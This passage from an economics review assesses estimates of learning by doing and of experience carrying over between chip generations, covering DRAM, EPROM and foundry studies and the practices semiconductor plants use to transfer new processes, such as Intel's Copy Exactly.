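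The constant for each firm absorbs most of the difference between a firm that had made many 64K chips when it launched the 256K and a firm that had made few. The 12.7% estimate therefore depends mainly on how a firm's costs changed as it went on making 64K chips alongside the new ones, which the industry did until 1995. Siebert suggests that firms may have kept old generations in production partly for the sake of this learning. But firms should have the least left to learn from a mature process with high yields. Perhaps they learned even more from the 64K chip in its early years, in which case 12.7% is too low. Or the estimate may reflect something else that lowered costs over the same period.

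Four of the 23 firms had never made a 64K chip. The equation uses the logarithm of experience, which is undefined at zero, so it can include these firms only if they are given a token amount of 64K output. These same firms would show most directly how much a newcomer loses by having no earlier experience.

The results for rivals are harder to accept. If they are right, a firm learned nothing from its rivals' 256K chips but learned as much from their 64K chips as from its own. Siebert explains that firms need time to absorb what competitors know. That is possible, but rivals' cumulative output is nearly the same for every firm in a given quarter and rises every quarter, so any steady improvement that all firms shared, such as better equipment, could look like learning from rivals. The equation's linear time trend should catch part of this, but it fits poorly if costs fell quickly at first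 and slowly later. The coefficient on rivals' 256K chips is also positive and five standard errors from zero, which suggests that the regression did not separate the two totals well.

If the figures are right, carry-over gave veterans less of an advantage than the 12.7% suggests, because newcomers would have learned from other firms' 64K chips too.

Siebert also checked whether experience from two generations back helped, and found no significant effect. He concludes that knowledge "fully depreciates after one generation". But the check had little chance of finding an effect even if there was one. For the 256K chip, two generations back means the 16K, which firms stopped selling after 1985, only three years after the 256K appeared. A firm's total output of 16K chips therefore changed little during the life of the 256K, so the constant for each firm would have absorbed almost all of any benefit.

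### Zero and 12.7% for the same step

Siebert writes that his finding supports Irwin and Klenow's. They had estimated no carry-over from the 64K to the 256K, so it does so only in the loose sense that they found some carry-over in other generations. In *Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle* (2002), he had instead cited them as evidence that learning stays mostly within a generation, and for that reason left carry-over out of his cost equation.

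The most important difference between the two studies is probably how old experience enters the formula. Irwin and Klenow add old and new chips into a single total, with a weight on the old ones. A large weight would have given the 256K a large head start, which would not have fitted the steep fall in its early price, so the estimated weight was pushed towards zero. Siebert gives the two kinds of experience separate terms. His term for 256K chips can account for a steep early fall whatever the term for 64K chips does, so the launch prices do not rule out carry-over.

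The separate terms imply that the percentage cost advantage from experience with the previous generation never fades. Suppose two firms are identical except that one has made 100 million 64K chips and the other 10 million. With an exponent of −0.196, the more experienced firm's cost is 36% lower on the first 256K chip and still 36% lower on the hundred-millionth. In Irwin and Klenow's formula, the advantage fades as new chips accumulate. Which is closer to the truth depends on what carries over. Good methods for tracing defects might help throughout a generation, while knowing how to set up a machine that both chips need would help only at the start.

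The treatment of cannibalisation explains almost none of the disagreement, because Siebert's carry-over rate hardly changed when he left cannibalisation out. The rest of the demand model may matter more. Irwin and Klenow assume a constant elasticity of 1.8, whereas Siebert's linear demand curves imply that demand responds much less to price when the price is low, so the two methods infer quite different margins late in a chip's life.

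The difference in years covered probably matters less. Irwin and Klenow's data end in 1992 and Siebert's in 1996, but the extra years come at the end of the 256K's life, when a head start should make little difference. Siebert also has only 18 more observations of this chip.

It would be a mistake to set 12.7% beside Irwin and Klenow's weights and read it as r = 0.127. Siebert's figure is the fall in cost when a firm doubles its old output, and r is the number of new chips that would teach as much as one old chip. His exponents do imply a value of r, but it changes all the time. An extra old chip lowers cost in proportion to 0.196 ÷ (old chips made), and an extra new chip in proportion to 0.341 ÷ (new chips made), so

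implied r = (0.196 ÷ 0.341) × (new chips made ÷ old chips made)

For a firm that has made 100 million 64K chips and one million 256K chips, the implied r is about 0.006. At the average levels of experience in Siebert's data, 64 million old chips and 83 million new ones, it is 0.74. A firm that had made ten times as many new chips as old ones would learn almost six times as much from another 64K chip as from another 256K chip, which is absurd. The percentages also hold only near the average price of about $14. In Siebert's equation, each doubling of 256K output lowers the cost by the same amount, roughly $3, which is under 2% of the launch price but more than the entire final price.

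Siebert's study is a good reason to distrust the precision of Irwin and Klenow's estimate of zero carry-over. It gives much weaker support for any particular amount of carry-over, because its own estimate is imprecise and comes mostly from a period when the 64K chip was already mature.

### How far the learning rate depends on the model

Siebert's 2002 paper applied the idea of cannibalisation to the 64K chip, using 293 observations, and the correction went in the opposite direction. The learning rate was 51% when he treated firms as sellers of a single generation, and fell to 28% when he allowed for the neighbouring generations.

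Siebert's 2002 and 2010 results differ mainly because in 2002 he also estimated how fiercely firms competed, using a number that is 0 if firms accept the market price and 1 if they behave as in the Cournot model. The estimate was 1.09 when he treated firms as selling one generation and 0.25 when he allowed for several. Firms selling several generations have an extra reason to limit output, because each generation takes sales from the others (cannibalisation). If they still produced as much as they did, they must have been competing harder than they seemed to be. Harder competition means thinner margins, so the inferred costs are closer to prices, and in these estimates that went with slower learning. In 2010 he fixed the number at 1, so cannibalisation could only widen the margins, and the estimated learning rate rose.

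The papers also differ in the chip they study and in how they treat earlier experience, so the comparison is imperfect. But the choice of what to assume rather than estimate matters. The 2010 paper assumes Cournot behaviour from firms that sell several generations, while the 2002 estimate for such firms was close to perfect competition.

In both papers the correction brought the learning rate closer to the conventional 20% to 30%, down from 51% in one and up from 11.7% in the other. Siebert points out each time that his figure is similar to what engineers report. This agreement is less reassuring because the same correction moved the two estimates in opposite directions.

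Zulehner's estimates add to the doubt because they depend on whether firms are assumed to consider how their rivals will respond. A firm that makes more chips now will have lower costs later, and its rivals may then cut back. When Zulehner allowed for this, she estimated learning rates of 32% for the 64K chip, 10% for the 256K and 13% for the 1M. When she assumed that firms committed themselves to a production plan at the start, the rates were 25%, about 5% and 12%. Estimates for the 256K range from about 5% to 21% across the models of Zulehner, Siebert, and Irwin and Klenow, which all use Dataquest's figures. The carry-over weight is harder to estimate than the learning rate, so it is likely to be at least as sensitive to these assumptions.

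Zulehner's work doesn't test carry-over, so it can't settle the disagreement. In her 2001 model, a firm starts each generation with no experience, and its costs depend only on its own and its rivals' output of that chip. She read Irwin and Klenow as having found no learning across generations, which gave her a reason to leave it out. In 2003 she published a version with five DRAM generations as *Testing Dynamic Oligopolistic Interaction*. In the abstract she describes learning by doing and learning between firms, but not between generations. If experience does carry over, models of this kind will tend to underestimate learning, because they treat an experienced firm's first chip of a new generation as if a beginner had made it.

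### Gruber's EPROMs and Intel's lead

In *Market Structure, Learning and Product Innovation*, Gruber (1995) thought semiconductors a good industry for studying innovation because each generation of chips has such a short life that the market changes much faster than in other industries. EPROMs also come in generations, and Intel led the market through a series of them.

Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found that EPROM makers learned mainly from their own production, but also significantly from their rivals'. It did not seem to matter whether the rivals were domestic or foreign. Irwin and Klenow's findings for DRAMs were similar. Gruber also found some indication that Japanese firms had a steeper learning curve, and that in some generations they were better at learning from foreign firms. Irwin and Klenow found no such difference in the speed of learning.

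The contrast is sharper on carry-over. Gruber calls learning between generations "pervasive", and writes that it seems to give an advantage to the first firms in a market and could explain why Intel stayed ahead. These conclusions come from the paper's abstract, which gives no carry-over weights or learning rates and doesn't explain how he measured them. "Pervasive" might mean that the effect was large, or only that it was detectable in most generations. Irwin and Klenow's results show that an effect can be detectable without being large.

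Gruber (1990), in *Product Innovation and Persistence of Leadership*, noted that each firm's market share rose and fell in a very regular pattern from one generation of chips to the next. He built a model to explain this and published a version as Gruber (1992), in *Persistence of Leadership in Product Innovation*. In the model, firms sell products that differ in quality, every buyer would prefer the newer product at the same price, and each firm decides when to release its next one. The model produces three patterns of market share, each tied to a different timing strategy. When Gruber added learning by doing, the patterns became stable over a series of new products, so a firm that led in one generation would tend to lead in the next.

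Intel's record fits this model, but a long lead is weak evidence that experience carries over. A firm that is always first to launch moves down the learning curve first every time, even if r is zero. It also has the market to itself for a while and can spend the profits on being first again. Intel invented the EPROM, so it probably had advantages in design and customer relations unrelated to how many chips it had made. To separate carry-over from these advantages, an economist would have to compare firms that launched at about the same time but had different amounts of earlier output.

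EPROMs may really have differed from DRAMs. According to Zulehner, Gruber's studies of DRAMs, which assumed a constant ratio of cost to price, found savings from large-scale production but no learning by doing. Perhaps successive EPROMs shared more of their manufacturing process than successive DRAMs did, so more of the old experience stayed useful. Irwin and Klenow's weights ranged from zero to 0.36 for DRAMs alone, so a higher figure for another kind of chip would not be surprising.

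Gruber suggested that carry-over between generations of EPROMs could give governments a reason to intervene, whereas Irwin and Klenow thought that support for DRAM makers would have only a temporary effect. But Gruber also found that foreign rivals learned from a firm about as readily as domestic ones did, so they would get some of the benefit.

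## Contract chip makers, 2004 to 2019

The studies described so far all concern memory chips, which companies design for themselves. Goldberg and colleagues studied factories that make other companies' designs to order. From data for 2004 to 2019, they estimated that 100 wafers made on a supplier's other process nodes give it as much experience on a given node as 18 wafers made on that node. This is firmer statistical evidence of carry-over than most of the DRAM estimates. But the estimate depends heavily on how they inferred costs from prices, and the other nodes include newer ones as well as older ones.

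### The foundry business

In the 1970s and 1980s most chip companies designed and made their own chips. In 1987 the Taiwanese government set up Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make chips that other firms had designed. Factories that do this are called foundries, and their customers include "fabless" firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, which own no factories. Taiwan makes about 59% of outsourced wafers, and American foundries make 4%.

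TSMC, like other foundries, runs many nodes at once. It raises output of a new node quickly and keeps selling it for years. It also makes many customers' designs on the same node, whereas a DRAM maker repeats one design.

The Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade association, asks fabless firms every quarter what they paid for each order of wafers, and gives those that answer a price benchmark. The survey records each foundry's country but not its name, so Goldberg and colleagues treated each country as a single supplier, with TSMC standing for Taiwan and SMIC for China. They averaged 17,089 responses into 1,847 observations, each of which is the average price that one country's foundries charged for one technology in one quarter.

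A "technology" here is a combination of wafer size and line width, roughly a node. Some of the groups are broad, and one covers 50 to 89 nanometres. An average quarter has about seven technologies, with about four countries selling each.

### What counts as experience

Goldberg and colleagues extended Irwin and Klenow's formula:

E = 1 + N + r × (T − N) + w × (W − N)

N is the number of wafers the supplier has made on the node in question, T is the number it has made on all nodes, and W is the number all suppliers worldwide have made on this node. T − N is the supplier's output on its other nodes, and W − N is other suppliers' output on the same node. As before, r is the carry-over weight, w is the weight on other suppliers' output, and cost varies with E^b. The 1 is there because a newcomer would otherwise have zero experience and an infinite cost.

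Irwin and Klenow counted only experience from the generation immediately before. This formula weights every other node equally, so for a foundry starting on 28 nanometres, a 500-nanometre wafer counts as much as a 40-nanometre one. It gives no weight to foreign output on other nodes.

The cost equation also controls for wages, chip complexity, and permanent differences between countries and between technologies. A separate constant for each quarter accounts for changes that affect every supplier, such as a fall in the price of silicon.

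To infer costs from prices, Goldberg and colleagues first estimated how readily buyers switch suppliers. A small supplier loses about 16% of its sales if it raises its price for a technology by 1%, while total sales fall by about 7% if the price of the whole technology rises by 1%. Because buyers are so sensitive to price, margins in the model are thin. The only supplier at a node charges at most 17% more than its cost, and a very small supplier at most 6.5% more, whereas a monopolist in Irwin and Klenow's model charged 2.25 times its cost.

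They then had to separate today's cost from the value of future savings, which Irwin and Klenow had struggled to do. They assumed that by the end of 2019 further experience hardly lowered costs, so they could infer each technology's final cost from its final price. They then worked backwards a quarter at a time, assuming that suppliers had correctly foreseen their own future output. They chose the values of b, r and w that made the unexplained part of each cost as unrelated as possible to what suppliers already knew, such as past output and the order in which they had entered. The assumption about 2019 is poor for any node that was still new, such as TSMC's 7-nanometre process.

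### Separating the sources of learning

Evidence about carry-over comes from differences between suppliers' product ranges. Some countries offered more technologies than others, started them earlier, or made ones closer in line width to the new technology. If experience carries over, a supplier with more output on other nodes should have lower costs on a given node than a supplier with the same output on that node but less on others.

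Late entrants provide evidence on whether chip makers learn from producers abroad. Taiwan and Japan sold 90-nanometre wafers early, at high prices that fell fast. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. If suppliers learned only from their own output on a node, China should have started with high costs and cut them quickly. Goldberg and colleagues infer that it had already benefited from what Taiwan and Japan had learned.

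They estimated the equation in three steps, counting more output as experience each time. Standard errors are in round brackets.

| Output that counts as experience | b | Weight on own other nodes (r) | Weight on foreign output (w) | Learning rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output on the node | −0.066 (0.007) | – | – | 4.49% (3.6% to 5.4%) |
| Plus own output on other nodes | −0.191 (0.050) | 0.174 (0.075) | – | 12.42% (6.3% to 18.1%) |
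| Plus foreign output on the node | −0.364 (0.054) | 0.179 (0.063) | 0.138 (0.058) | 22.32% (16.4% to 27.9%) |

The learning rate rises at each step because a bigger head start makes the estimated learning curve steeper, as in Irwin and Klenow's carry-over regressions. The final rate is close to their average of 20%.

The carry-over weight in the last row is 2.8 standard errors above zero, with a plausible range of about 0.06 to 0.30. A supplier learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes on the node itself as from a foreign wafer. But the rest of the world has often made more than seven times as many wafers as the supplier, so foreign output can add more to its total experience.

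### What a weight of 0.18 is worth

Suppose a supplier has made 1,000 wafers on a new node and 10,000 on its others, and nobody abroad has made any on the new node. With r = 0.18, it has about 2,800 units of experience instead of 1,000. With b = −0.36, its cost is multiplied by 2.8^−0.36, or about 0.69, a saving of 31% compared with no carry-over. If b is fixed, the saving is between about 15% and 39% over the plausible range for r.

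Foreign output reduces the advantage of carry-over. If suppliers abroad have already made 20,000 wafers on the node, their output adds 2,800 units of experience whether or not the supplier has other nodes. A supplier with other nodes then has 5,600 units and one without has 3,800, so carry-over saves only 13%. Carry-over therefore matters most to suppliers that are among the first to use a node. It also matters less as the supplier's own output on the node grows, as in Irwin and Klenow's formula.

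Goldberg drew a bolder conclusion in a commentary carried by the Taipei Times (2024), writing that learning in semiconductors is less specific to the node than to the firm, and that TSMC's advantage lies in moving its knowledge across technologies. In the example without foreign output, this is true at first, since the other nodes supply 1,800 of the 2,800 units, but it stops being true once the supplier has made more than 1,800 wafers on the new node. The 2026 estimates imply that a wafer made on the node itself adds between five and six times as much experience as a wafer made on another node.

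### How the estimates changed between versions

Goldberg and colleagues first published their results in July 2024, using data up to 2015. *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper, gives a learning rate of 3.4% when only a supplier's experience at the same node is counted, and 4.7% when its experience at other nodes is added. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, slides, October 2025) extended the data to 2019 and reported much faster learning.

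| Version | Learning rate, all experience counted | Carry-over weight r (standard error) | Weight on foreign output w (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 8% | 0.07 (0.03) | 0.14 (0.03) |
| October 2025 | 44% | 0.23 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.02) |
| February 2026 | 22% | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.14 (0.06) |

The carry-over weight is more than two standard errors above zero in every version, which is some evidence that the effect exists, but its size is much less certain. In the example without foreign output, carry-over would save the supplier 6% or less with the 2024 estimates, 63% with the 2025 estimates and 31% with the 2026 estimates. In the 2025 version, carry-over was also close to zero (r = 0.01) when the estimate included a supplier's own nodes but not foreign output.

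The estimated fall in a small supplier's sales after a 1% price rise also changed, from 2.6% to 6.4% to 16.5%, so the inferred margins became much thinner. The standard errors understate the uncertainty in these results because they reflect only sampling variation, not changes to the model.

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Goldberg and colleagues tried other assumptions about how foundries compete, and the learning rate stayed between 22.1% and 22.9%. This test is weaker than it looks because margins hardly vary in the model, so one alternative, which fixes the ratio of price to net cost (cost less the value of future savings), gave almost the same answer as the others. A newer abstract no longer mentions learning by doing, although the team still lists its model among the paper's methods.

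### What else could explain the early prices

In the model, a supplier that went from a monopoly to one of many small sellers would cut its price by only about 9%. Apart from that and the model's allowance for future savings, any fall in price has to count as a fall in cost. The 2026 model cannot produce a margin above about 14%, but TSMC's reported operating margin (its profit after running costs as a share of revenue) averaged 38.9% over the years covered by the 2024 version. TSMC's margin over the cost of one more wafer should be even higher, because operating profit is what remains after paying for research and equipment. If TSMC's margins are widest when a node is new, the model would count their later decline as learning.

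Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017), in *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement*, studied foundry prices from the same trade association and explained them differently. Customers are slow to switch foundries because moving a design means paying again for investment and calibration. Taiwanese foundries typically started a technology at least two years before Chinese ones and could charge their early customers more, while Chinese foundries had to offer a discount to win business. In a VoxEU article, the same economists put that discount at about $600 a wafer, or 35%, on entry. It shrank to about $150 after five years, and they attribute the remaining gap to lasting differences in quality.

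If switching foundries is costly, latecomers should have to charge low prices to win buyers, which would produce the price pattern that Goldberg and colleagues use to identify learning from abroad, even without any learning. They answer another objection, that China may have subsidised its early production, by pointing out that latecomers from other countries also entered at low prices. But switching costs would explain those low prices too. With buyers as responsive as they estimate, a foundry that charged 35% less than a rival for wafers of equal quality would sell about 1,200 times as many. Because their model has no switching costs, they have to explain the modest sales of real entrants by assuming that buyers thought poorly of their wafers. Byrne and colleagues warn that inferring quality from market shares in this way makes new suppliers look worse than they are.

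Goldberg and colleagues think lower costs explain China's lower prices more plausibly than lower quality does, because Chinese foundries had higher yields. Between 2005 and 2008, buyers reported yields above 75% on all their Chinese orders and on 89% of their Taiwanese ones. But China entered each technology later, when the process was more mature. In 2011 and 2012, when the survey collected exact yields, they differed by about one percentage point after adjusting for chip complexity, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

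Prices can also fall because of a company's pricing policy. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, said in an interview that when he ran the integrated-circuit business at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s, the company lowered its prices automatically every quarter to gain share, even when the market did not require it. Goldberg cites this as evidence that chip makers take future learning into account when they set prices. If a foundry did the same, its prices would fall smoothly whether or not its costs did.

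These problems probably make the estimates of both the learning rate and carry-over too high. A latecomer usually has output on other nodes, so the regression can attribute part of its entry discount to that experience. The size of the bias is unknown.

### Countries in place of firms

The survey doesn't name foundries, so it is hard to tell carry-over within a firm from learning between firms. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) describes how GlobalFoundries took over factories in Germany from the chip company AMD in 2009, bought a foundry company in Singapore in 2010, and acquired IBM's American chip plants in 2015. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, the German, Singaporean and American plants are three different suppliers. If GlobalFoundries used what it learned on an older node in Singapore to make a newer one in Germany, the equation would not capture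 this, because foreign output on other nodes has no weight in it. If the two sites shared lessons about the same node, the equation would treat that as learning from abroad.

The opposite happens in Taiwan, where TSMC and its rival UMC both have their headquarters and most of their factories. If one learned from the other's older nodes, that would count as carry-over within a single supplier. TSMC's size limits this error, but the baseline has only seven countries or regions, so misclassifying one or two could matter.

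The constants for each country are another reason for caution. With everything else in the equation held equal, costs in every other country were 4% to 7% lower than in Taiwan. Goldberg and colleagues interpret the gap as subsidies, which Taiwan did not appear to be paying. But Taiwan also has the most experience, and if the equation overstates how much that experience lowers costs, Taiwan's constant must be higher to match its actual prices.

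The weight of 0.18 also combines learning from older nodes with learning from newer ones. When a leading foundry opens the newest node, all of its other output is on older nodes, so the weight measures how much that earlier experience helps with the new node. For a node that has been in production for ten years, much of the other output is on newer nodes. A foundry may well use better inspection methods from a new line to improve an old one, but that isn't evidence of how much experience carries over to a new generation. If experience with nearby nodes helps more than experience with distant ones, the weight also understates what a foundry learns from the node just before.

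### Would foundries carry over more than memory makers?

The weights alone do not show that foundries carry over more experience than DRAM makers. The foundry weight of 0.18 is in the middle of Irwin and Klenow's estimates for DRAMs, which ranged from zero to 0.36. But the foundry weight applies to the output of all a foundry's nodes, whereas Irwin and Klenow counted a single generation, so the same weight gives a foundry more experience in total.

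There are two reasons to expect a real difference between foundries and memory makers, although the data do not test them. Yui Kimura argued that learning in memory production is product-specific because each device needs its own process and photomasks. A foundry makes hundreds of wafers from one customer's masks and then switches to another's, so much of what it learns on a node has to concern the process itself, and that knowledge is more likely to be useful on the next node. Foundries also keep old nodes in production for much longer than the three to five years of a DRAM generation, so engineers have more chances to move between old and new lines.

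Miao found that more than 90% of foundries' upgrades since 2003 were by a single node. People in the industry told him that success depends on better equipment and precise process control, and he thinks that control comes from accumulated experience. The few firms that skipped an advanced node had at most about 5% of the world's capacity for the node they jumped to. This suggests that each node prepares a firm for the next, but the preparation might come from research as much as from production.

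TSMC's managers also told investors that they expected the 7-nanometre process to "benefit greatly" from the 10-nanometre one, and an improved version, N7+, to "ride on N7 learning". These were forecasts by a company with an interest in sounding confident, and N7+ was a variant of an existing process rather than a full generation. But the statements do show which node was expected to help which, and a single weight for all of a supplier's other nodes cannot show that.

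## Bringing a new process into a factory

Price and output data can suggest that experience carries over, but they do not show how a factory keeps what it has learned. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected data from inside chip plants around the world for the Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing study. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nile Hatch and David Mowery, 1998) uses these data to examine what happens when a plant takes on a new process. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) summarises an early version of the statistical work and describes how two companies handled the introduction of new processes.

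### Why some plants learn faster

Hatch and Mowery had data over time on the defect density of each new process, the D in the yield formula, so they did not have to infer costs from prices. They could compare how many defects each process started with, how fast the number fell, and what the plant was doing in the meantime. The plants made DRAMs and other memory, logic chips, and ASICs, which are chips designed for a particular use or customer.

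Defects fell faster when managers put more engineers onto experiments and organised problem-solving, so the speed of learning did not depend on production volume alone. This work reduced "parametric" defects, which occur when a step strays outside its physical tolerances (a film comes out slightly too thick, for example). These defects are a more serious problem in a new process than in a mature one, because engineers do not yet know the right settings. These findings are the evidence behind Hatch and Mowery's view that learning comes from deliberate work.

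The size of this effect is uncertain because managers do not assign engineers at random. The data will understate the effect if managers send extra engineers to the processes in most trouble, and overstate it if they send them to the products they care about most, which may also get the best machines.

Deliberate learning takes production capacity and engineers' time. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, a theoretical paper by Terwiesch and Bohn, treats learning as a series of experiments that use up capacity in the short run, so a plant has to choose between selling more chips now and improving its yield sooner. Engineers are also scarce. When a new process arrives, they leave the older ones to debug it, and Hatch and Mowery found that this disrupted learning on the older processes. According to Appleyard and colleagues, the yields and output of existing products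 may also fall, and the damage is worse when a plant introduces several processes at once, as some of the Berkeley plants tried to do.

Irwin and Klenow measured carry-over from the overlap between generations, but if the engineers have moved to the new chip, the plant probably learns little from the old chips it is still making. Goldberg and colleagues count output on newer nodes as useful experience for older ones, but in a plant that runs both, a newer node is likely to hold the older ones back at first.

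Plants that began with many defects found it very hard to catch up, especially on the processes with the finest lines. This fits badly with Irwin and Klenow's formula, in which a head start fades as new output accumulates, and better with Siebert's, in which it lasts. But the plants that started well may have been better run throughout, which would explain the lasting gap even if the good start had no lasting benefit.

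Appleyard and colleagues estimated the cost of a bad start by applying the actual yields of eight 4M DRAM processes to an assumed cost of $1,000 per eight-inch wafer. The average chip cost about $15 before accounting for failures. One early producer's poor yields made its chips cost almost $14 more each than those of the best of the eight. Another process started so badly that the extra cost reached $1,465 a chip, which implies that only about one chip in a hundred worked. The differences narrowed but had not disappeared after three years.

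Being late to market cost DRAM producers more than low starting yields did, because the price of a new DRAM falls quickly. Companies therefore have a strong reason to start production with a process they do not fully understand.

### What a company loses between development and production

Most chip makers other than ASIC producers develop a new process in a separate development plant and then transfer it to a high-volume factory. Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learn in development applies only in the plant where they learned it, so the company in effect loses that knowledge in the transfer.

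Appleyard and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard to move a new process from a development plant to a volume factory. Many steps depend on know-how that engineers cannot easily reproduce on different equipment. The factory may process ten times as many wafers as the development plant, so engineers may have to change how they calibrate and maintain the machines. The process documents often cover one step at a time and leave out failed experiments. Those details may exist only in an engineer's lab book or memory, so the factory doesn't get them unless that engineer comes too.

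Hatch and Mowery found that companies did better when they had a dedicated development plant, when it was on the same site as the receiving factory, and when the two had identical equipment. Each practice makes sense if the problem is lost knowledge. Engineers in a dedicated plant can experiment without interrupting production, engineers on the same site can walk over and ask questions, and settings are more likely to work on an identical machine.

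These are associations, and a well-managed company may adopt all three practices but do well for other reasons. Differences between firms remained significant after the economists accounted for the practices, so much of the variation in performance comes from something else. The practices also explained much less among ASIC makers, which change their processes often and in small steps and seldom use development plants.

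In a talk published in the National Research Council's workshop report *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery said that foundries upgrade their processes more often and more gradually than other chip makers. This could help explain why Goldberg and colleagues found carry-over among foundries, since a smaller change leaves more of the old knowledge usable.

DRAM makers did most of their problem-solving on the first version of each generation. When they later redesigned the same chip to take up less space (a "shrink"), they had fewer problems developing and transferring the process. So experience seems to carry over well between versions of one generation, where much of the process stays the same.

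Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, put the loss into a formula:

gain in knowledge = α × learning effort − β × change to the recipe

The recipe is all the instructions for running the process. The parameter α measures how fast engineers learn it, and β measures how much of their knowledge stops applying with each change, even though they have forgotten nothing. Terwiesch and Xu compare this to a pianist who has mastered a simple piece and moves on to a harder one. Her first attempt will sound worse, but she has the potential to sound better, so the model also tracks the quality of the recipe itself.

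Terwiesch and Xu studied changes during the launch of a single process, but the same reasoning applies to a new generation. The amount of knowledge that survives depends on both how much the company had learned and how much it changes. A single value of r therefore cannot describe a company that makes a small change in one generation and a large one in the next.

The difficulty of introducing a new process depends on the kinds of changes involved as well as their number. A new process combines steps the company already runs, new steps on machines it already owns, and new steps on new machines. New steps on new machines are the hardest to develop, but familiar steps can also give unexpected results when engineers run them alongside new ones. One plant manager told Appleyard and colleagues that "every new module will have at least one major problem to solve" (a module is a group of related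 steps, such as etching).

### Two ways to manage the change

Appleyard and colleagues studied two companies under the pseudonyms Supreme Technologies (ST) and Multiplex Electronics (ME). About 90% of the steps in ST's process for a new memory chip were new, compared with a more usual 50% to 55%. ST had studied its previous transfers and written rules for doing better, but it broke some of those rules. It switched the receiving factory no more than six months before the transfer began, and the new one used wafers of a different diameter from the development plant's.

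The development plant was also too small. It had only one of each of several critical machines, so experiments had to queue. In the third year, ST's senior managers told the plant to make chips for sale as well, to recover some of the money lost through the delays. This took engineers away from finishing the process.

ST planned to have the process running in the development plant within two years. After 18 months it reorganised the core team, keeping only one original member, and the new team needed another year and a half. The managers later said they should have started with a shrink of an existing chip, which would have let ST introduce some of the new steps in its factories before designing the new product.

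ME tried to keep at least 70% of its steps and equipment from one process generation to the next. It also avoided changing the chip and the process together. It made the first version of a new chip on a process developed for an earlier chip, and brought in more of the new steps with the first shrink. Engineers then had fewer possible causes to consider if yields were poor.

ME developed each process in a "hybrid" plant that went on to make chips in commercial volumes, so the first increase in production needed no transfer. A larger factory took over several months later. Before that, its engineers and technicians spent six months to a year at the hybrid plant helping to raise output. They returned with experience of running the process at scale and a large binder of specifications, which included a guide to possible patterns of failure. During the transfer, the two plants each did part of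 the processing on more than 200 test wafers to check that the process matched. The hybrid plant then kept the process running for at least another year as a comparison for the larger factory.

After each project, a team at ME also reviewed every phase and sent a memo on the problems and remedies to the people developing the next process. ST had done one study of several past projects. ST's troubles show that rules achieve little if managers set them aside when a project runs late.

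ME expected the receiving factory's yield to come within 1% of the hybrid plant's. It also wanted the hybrid plant to have no more than 0.2 defects per square centimetre before the handover, which means a yield of about 82% for a one-square-centimetre chip under the random-defect model. These figures were goals rather than measured results. The comparison covers only one process at each company, a memory process at ST and a logic process at ME. ME kept more steps, moved more people and copied more equipment, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

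### Intel's Copy Exactly

In the 1980s, each of Intel's half-dozen large factories had a manager with full control over how it ran. Craig Barrett, who was in charge of manufacturing, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that plants with nominally the same technology used different machines and recipes, and that moving a product between them was almost impossible. He told 21 senior manufacturing executives that every factory would have to look the same, and made clear that they could not outvote him.

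On Intel's 1-micron process, each factory in effect went through the same learning curve separately. Two factories that were already running other processes altered the new one to suit their own methods, and needed months of special effort to catch up. In the Intel paper *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) concluded that uncontrolled innovation by engineers can limit output during a transfer. On the 0.8-micron process, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to become equal. Intel introduced Copy Exactly in the early 1990s and used it for the 0.5-micron generation.

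The rule was to copy everything that might affect the process, unless copying was physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. This covered the machines, their software and settings, and even the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. The engineers copied such small details because the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect on a process, and they could not know in advance which detail would cause the next problem. They recorded every difference they could not avoid, along with the risk it posed and a plan for dealing with it.

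Intel's engineers then checked the copy at four levels. They first compared the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures, and then the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film. Next they used test structures on the wafer to check whether groups of steps worked together, and finally they compared the finished chips. The new factory had to pass a statistical test at each level before the engineers went on to the next.

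If the results did not match, the engineers had to find the cause, looking back to earlier levels if necessary. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting something else. For example, if a film comes out too thin because too little gas is reaching the wafer, running the machine for longer might correct the thickness but leave the composition wrong. If nobody measures the composition, the fault will turn up much later and be harder to trace.

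Factories could still improve the process, but a committee had to approve each change, and the development and production plants adopted approved changes together, normally within a week. Production engineers could lead improvements only once the process was stable and running at high volume.

Copying a process makes faults easier to find because it leaves fewer possible causes. On the 0.5-micron process, engineers noticed a subtle flaw in the chips' metal lines. They only had to check the known differences from the original process and look for copying errors, which left two possible causes. Within a week, an experiment traced the flaw to a typing error in a recipe. Two new factories matched the yields of the development line, and afterwards all three adopted each other's improvements.

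Most of the evidence for Copy Exactly comes from Intel's comparisons of later generations with earlier ones, but other things also changed between generations. Barrett and other executives toured Japanese factories in the mid-1980s, and Intel then trained the whole company in statistical methods for controlling production. Barrett says that by 1990 Japanese executives were regularly visiting Intel to see how it made chips, which means much of the improvement came before Copy Exactly. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer 2019), a history of this period, attributes Intel's parity with Japanese producers by the early 1990s to a broad set of changes, including standard factories and Japanese operating methods. Hatch and Mowery's result on identical equipment is useful here because it comes from many companies.

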